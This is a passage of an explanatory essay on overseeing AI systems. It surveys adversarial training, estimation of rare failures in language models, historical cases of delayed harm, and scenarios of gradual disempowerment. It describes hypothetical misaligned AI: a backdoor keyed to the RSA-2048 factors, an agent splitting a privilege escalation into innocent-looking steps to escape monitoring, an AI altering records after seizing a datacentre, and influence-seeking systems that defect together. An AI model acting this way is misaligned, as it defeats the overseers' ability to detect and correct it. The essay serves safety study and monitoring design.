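3. The attackers look for another range with a high estimate, and the process repeats.

For example, attackers might suspect that an AI would misbehave if it saw proof that its overseers had lost control. They may not be able to forge a convincing proof, but they could describe the internal activity that such a proof would probably cause and have the developers train against that. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to continue until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

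An early mathematical result gives some support to searching where catastrophes are likely. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, considers developers who choose test situations using their best guess about which ones are dangerous. The guess can be poor, as long as it doesn't give any dangerous situation much less weight than it should. If it gives each one at least a hundredth of the right weight, the number of tests needed depends on that fraction rather than on how rare catastrophes are in ordinary use. But the result assumes that developers can see how risky each action is during testing, which again requires a judge. A good enough guess may also be very difficult to find, according to the post.

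*Low Probability Estimation* describes simple versions of relaxed adversarial training as promising but expresses doubt that ARC's ambitious version will work. The attackers would have to describe a complex range of realistic inputs and predict that the AI might fail on some of them, without being able to name one. Their estimate of the chance of failure would also have to be very reliable, because otherwise training might lower the estimate without making the AI safer.

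The post also repeats an example from Christiano, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is extremely hard to factor. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so it knows nobody has faked the signal. Developers who don't know the factors can't include them in a test, and any range of inputs they describe will give the right factors an astronomically low probability. The estimated risk would then be too small for training to have any effect. ARC acknowledges this problem, and the former researcher doesn't know of a proposed solution.

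### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events on events that are easy to recognize. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular token, or piece of text, as their next output. They used a simple check for that token, so they couldn't misidentify it. The true probabilities, measured by running the models on more than four billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods based on the models' activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

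The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest tokens, these searches often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in practice. Without this correction, their main activation-based method tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. A new activation-based method was usually more accurate, but the older one did better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily. Developers checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the older method, since an estimate of zero could lead them to release a dangerous system.

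In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and more harmful behavior. They tried to predict how models would respond to up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, then used the pattern among the ten riskiest requests to predict how likely the worst request in a larger set was to produce one. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of this kind, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

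Their judges were also simple. For dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they mostly checked for a specific sentence or keyword, and for power-seeking they checked which answer the model chose in a multiple-choice question. Their method assumes that requests in ordinary use resemble those in the test, which may not be true if attackers change their approach. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* (2026) adds that the pattern may reflect how much the requests in a dataset vary more than how often a model fails in any one situation.

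In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They judged the answers with a classifier trained to score harmfulness. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

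With so many samples, even a very low false-alarm rate could distort the results. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the requests. The classifier is probably more accurate than that, because when another model, Olmo-3-7B, was tested, it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, their rate for that model can't be much higher than one in 50,000.

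Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples each time. They altered each model's activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give those answers. This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. To use this method for hidden backdoors, developers would need an altered model that writes the kind of backdoor the original might write, and a judge who can recognize it.

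In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 answers for an estimate. They used a formula to score how long or repetitive each answer was. They kept the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, varied them to get even more extreme answers, and repeated this several times. If a tenth of the answers pass each of five steps, the probability of passing all five is one in 100,000. The prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use.

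The method needs a judge who can tell when an answer is getting closer to the failure. This is easy when the failure is a 10,000-word answer, since a 2,000-word answer is closer to that than a 100-word one. It would be much harder for a backdoor that depends on two lines of code, because a change that contains only one of them may look harmless.

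## Harm that appears late or only in total

A change that contains half of a backdoor looks harmless because it does no harm on its own. An overseer who reads one action at a time will also have trouble recognizing an action that causes harm years later, or one that adds slightly to a harm to which thousands of other actions contribute. A more knowledgeable judge would help much more with some of these cases than with others.

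### What a single action can show

People can recognize some delayed harm before it happens. If an AI schedules a command that will delete a hospital's records in six months, an engineer can read the command today and see what it will do. The harm is harder to recognize if the AI recommends a new lining for water pipes that will start to release a poison after ten years. The engineer can compare the ingredients with known poisons, but if nobody knows how the material ages, reading the proposal more carefully won't reveal the danger. Still, all the harm comes from one action, so someone who knew enough chemistry could recognize it.

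When many actions cause harm together, knowing more about any one of them doesn't help an overseer recognize the harm. Suppose an aquifer refills fast enough to supply 1,000 wells, and AI advisers working for different farmers help them drill 3,000. An overseer who reads one drilling application is right that it isn't catastrophic, because the aquifer would run dry at almost the same time without that well. She could be right about all 3,000 applications, with a miss rate of zero, and the farmers would still lose their water. She would have to know about the other wells to see the problem.

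Other actions are harmful only in combination. An agent might create an account for making backups, give it wider permissions a week later, and exempt it from monitoring the week after that. Administrators do each of these things for good reasons, but together they give the agent control that nobody monitors. Blocking any one of the three would prevent the harm, and an overseer who could see the first two steps could recognize the danger at the third. Hossain's volunteers similarly refused more unsafe requests when they could see what the agent had already done. But the overseer would have to know which earlier steps mattered. There are about 166 million ways to choose three actions from 1,000, and different people may have approved the three that matter.

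### Thalidomide, leaded petrol and XZ Utils

People had to judge unfamiliar products and software long before AI agents existed. Three cases show what reviewers can miss, but not how often they miss it, because people remember these cases for what went wrong.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It looked unusually safe because even very large doses didn't kill laboratory animals, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug can damage a baby's limbs and organs if the mother takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, but the damage usually became visible only at birth, about eight months later. Doctors took years to connect the defects to the drug. The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany that month. By the usual estimates,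 thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children.

In December 1960, the *British Medical Journal* had published an earlier warning about thalidomide, a letter from a doctor whose patients had developed signs of nerve damage after taking it for a long time. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, had already refused to approve it because she found the evidence of safety too weak. After reading the letter, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. She never predicted the birth defects, but she kept the drug off the American market by refusing to approve something she didn't understand. Some American children were still affected, because the company that wanted to sell it had already given samples to doctors. The same caution can also delay good drugs, and she couldn't tell from the application whether thalidomide was one of them.

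Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, after researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. Five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban if the government regulated the fuel. It added that longer and wider use might prove more dangerous.

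Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave a much clearer warning in 1925. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and driving cars that needed it, before the public and the government noticed. Strong evidence of harm to the general population came only in the 1960s and 1970s. It included a 1979 study by Herbert Needleman that linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores. The United States banned the fuel for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. Although the committee had inspected the right substance and knew the relevant danger, examining a few hundred men in the 1920s couldn't show what decades of exhaust from millions of cars would do.

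XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The next year, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, and Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor. The releases looked to other developers like routine updates from a colleague with a good record, and nobody found the backdoor by reviewing the code.

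Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published a warning on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. A testing tool had already reported errors in that release, and developers at Fedora, which makes a version of Linux, had worked with Tan to fix them without suspecting the cause. The complaints about Collin look suspicious in hindsight, but impatient users often make similar ones.

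The XZ backdoor is unusually close to Shlegeris's example, because it gave its owner a secret way into computers through the program used for remote logins. Security experts easily saw how dangerous it was once Freund described it. This supports Shlegeris's view that people would understand such an action, but it also shows that they can miss one in code that anyone can inspect. Freund's discovery depended on a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

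### When delay gives people time

The delay in the XZ case helped the defenders. The bad releases had mostly reached test versions of Linux, nobody was known to have used the backdoor, and people could remove it by returning to an older release. With thalidomide, the damage was permanent months before anyone could see it, and the delay gave doctors more time to prescribe the drug. If 1,000 women a month take a harmful drug in early pregnancy and the damage appears eight months later, about 8,000 will have taken it before anyone sees the first affected baby.

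The important period is the time before the harm becomes irreversible, which may be much shorter than the time before it becomes visible. Even a weak check can become useful if repeated during that period. If people have a 2% chance each day of discovering a hidden backdoor, their chance of finding it is about 50% within 34 days and 99.9% within a year.

The calculation assumes that people's chance of finding the backdoor stays the same every day. But an AI that has taken over its datacentre could meanwhile alter the records to make itself harder to discover. Delay also makes some actions harder to reverse, even if nobody hides anything. By the time governments wanted to remove lead from petrol, for example, many drivers owned cars designed for leaded petrol.

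Delay is mostly useful when people can still undo the action and have an independent way to find out about it, and mostly harmful when people keep repeating the action in the meantime or when other people and machines come to depend on it. Slow recognition can make even low-stakes work dangerous, because the time before anyone notices a mistake adds to the delay before retraining in Christiano's formula. If an AI wastes $10 on every order and nobody notices for 100,000 orders, the loss is $1 million.

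### Deterioration in small pieces

Christiano thinks the world could be unsafe even if each decision had low stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there through a thousand small steps that people didn't understand. This would be harder to deal with than the wells. Wells are easy to understand, so the overseer only needs to count them, but she can't add up the effects of actions she doesn't understand.

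Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a fuller account. It begins with AI systems that are very good at reaching goals people can measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes. For a while this also reduces crime. When reported crimes fall but crime doesn't, people notice and choose a better measure. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to do this themselves, and they rely on AI to correct the measures as well. A police system might then keep complaints low by hiding its own failures. People really would be getting richer for a time, and Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

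Christiano then considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would do useful work at first to gain more responsibility, so an overseer who inspected their early actions might find nothing bad. Many of them could stop cooperating at the same time during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when people were too weak to recover. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the larger danger.

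In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that if alignment fails, he expects by default that the world would "gradually drift off the rails", with people having less and less idea of what was happening. He compared people in that situation to a rich person whose instructions to subordinates never come to anything. By the time people wanted to take work back from AI systems, they might have no other efficient way to get it done. The AI systems might also be able to stop them, since the systems could by then be running most of the world's important militaries.

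### Sudden collapse and gradual loss of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. In the usual scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", one extremely capable AI pursues a harmful goal, gains control of connected systems such as factories and power grids, and becomes harder to stop as it grows. In her alternative, the "accumulative" scenario, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

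Her example is set in 2040. Disinformation, surveillance, insecure household devices and mass unemployment have already done a lot of damage when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't trust each other enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. An overseer could recognize the cyberattack as dangerous, but couldn't see that it might end civilization without knowing how fragile everything else had become.

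Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any collapse:

1. Companies and governments need people's work and taxes, which gives them a reason to provide much of what people want.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better replacement for people in more and more jobs, and organizations that don't use it fall behind.
3. People lose wages and bargaining power, so companies and governments have less reason to serve them.
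4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of replacing more people.

Trying to fix one part of this process can make another part worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to its citizens, but the citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the economy might keep growing and elections might continue.

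Both accounts involve diffuse harm, but an overseer would have more to notice in Kasirzadeh's. A disinformation campaign is harmful by itself, even if its contribution to a later collapse is hard to see. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a shop that replaces its bookkeeper with a more accurate AI may have done nothing wrong, and the AI may do exactly what the owner wants. California's law, which counts only harm from a single incident, would probably not cover this kind of decline.

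*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. It notes that assessing this loss involves values as well as facts, because people can disagree about which kinds of influence matter.

### Objections to the gradual scenarios

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts describe how problems reinforce each other but leave out what might slow them down. He expects people to organize, resist and come into conflict over AI, perhaps in response to what they think it will do rather than what it has already done. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, though Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance might also fail because, as Kulveit and colleagues explain, wealthy companies could influence the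 governments and cultures that people would use to oppose them.

She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a future collapse would be permanent.

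*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, questions whether people as a whole would lose economic power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and receive the profits. A small minority owns most of that capital, so it is more likely that a few people would become extremely powerful. If these people had truthful AI advisers, the critique argues, they would probably learn that they were about to lose control and cooperate to prevent it. Its rough guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most people would lose their influence whether power went to a few people or everyone lost it, and an overseer reading one decision at a time would have trouble noticing either outcome.

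The critique also says that gradual change would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. That is plausible if they notice early enough and can still reverse the change. Leaded petrol shows that decades may not be enough when a warning is easy to dismiss and people already depend on the product.

### Monitoring trends instead of actions

If single actions don't reveal diffuse harm, people can measure the total effect. For the wells, someone could measure the water level. In the later stages of the leaded petrol case, a US health survey found that average blood lead levels fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as the use of lead in petrol declined. This strengthened the argument for removing the remaining lead.

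Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measurements of human influence, such as how much of the economy's income goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies that would monitor different parts of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She replies to the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to predict by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. But that doesn't show the monitoring would work, and she acknowledges that researchers still need to find out which signs would warn early of a collapse.

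Anthropic already monitors patterns of use on a smaller scale. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which makes money from fake ad clicks. A classifier that judges each click separately can't tell the difference. In their system, a model summarizes each interaction, then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports the overall pattern. People review the cases it flags. Staff compared a sample of the single-interaction summaries with the originals, and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm.

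The system can find some harmful combinations, but it usually looks at one user at a time. Someone could hide the harm by dividing the work between accounts. The farmers with their wells would also each look innocent. A summary might also leave out a detail that seemed unimportant in one interaction but mattered when combined with another.

Anthropic's tool Clio looks for patterns across many users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used it to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a high risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, the share with a moderate or severe risk of some kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

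Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. People might have been using Claude differently, or different people might have been giving feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that tracked only user satisfaction would have thought things were going well. This is a small example of the problem in *What failure looks like*, where a measure improves while the thing people care about gets worse.

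Even with reliable measurements, people need to know how much change is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control over military systems until they had already given up their authority. It suggests using forecasts and long-term studies to detect the change earlier. But Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the point at which human influence becomes critically weak. If workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 50%, people could measure the drop but would still have to judge whether it was dangerous.

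Monitoring trends is a good response to diffuse harm when people know what to measure, but it can't replace inspection. Three changes to a backup account won't noticeably affect any average, and a single harmful action may do its damage before there is a trend to measure. People also have to be willing to act on what they find. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around limits on AI, especially the most expensive limits, and countries that adopt such limits on their own may fall behind those that don't.
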